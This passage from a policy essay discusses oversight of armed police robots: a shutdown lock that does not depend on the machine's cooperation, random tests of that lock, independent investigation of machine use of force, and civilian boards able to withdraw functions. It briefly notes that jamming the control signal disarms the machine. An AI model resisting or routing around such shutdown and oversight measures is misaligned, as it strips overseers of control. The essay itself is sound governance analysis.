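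The means of shutdown should be tested and should not depend on the machine's cooperation. One design keeps the weapon locked unless separate hardware receives a fresh coded signal from a supervisor every second. If the supervisor lets go of a switch or the radio link fails, the weapon locks. An attacker could disarm the machine by jamming the signal, but this is usually better than leaving the weapon working, because the machine has no life to defend. The department should test the lock at random times during ordinary service, including when the machine is about to finish a task.

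*Independent investigation* should follow every use of force, which under the UN definition includes aiming a weapon at someone to make them obey. Some existing laws may not cover machines. In California, the attorney general must investigate an "officer-involved shooting" that kills an unarmed civilian, but a department could argue that no officer was involved if the machine fired by itself. A legislature could prevent that dispute by naming machines in the law.

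The investigators would need an exact copy of the software from the time of the shooting to replay the encounter and change one detail at a time. They should also have the power to stop every machine that runs the same software from using force during the investigation, since all of them may share the fault.

*A civilian board* could act when the machine does what its designers intended but what they intended is the problem. If the police chief thinks it is right to shock a man for ignoring two orders, neither she nor the engineers will see a fault to correct. A board could disagree and withdraw the system. Many American oversight boards can only advise the police, so a city would have to give its board this power by law. The city could also make approval expire every year, so that keeping the machine required a yearly vote.

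A board may still fail the people most at risk, because most of its members could share the raters' prejudice, especially if they rarely meet the police. Reserving seats for people from heavily patrolled neighbourhoods would help, as would paying for an expert who doesn't work for the police or the manufacturer. Withdrawing machines can also lead to deaths. A city that grounded all its drones after one false alarm would lose the kind of pictures that let officers in Redmond see that the boys' rifles were replicas. The board should therefore be able to remove one function, such as a Taser or a gun detector, and leave the camera running.
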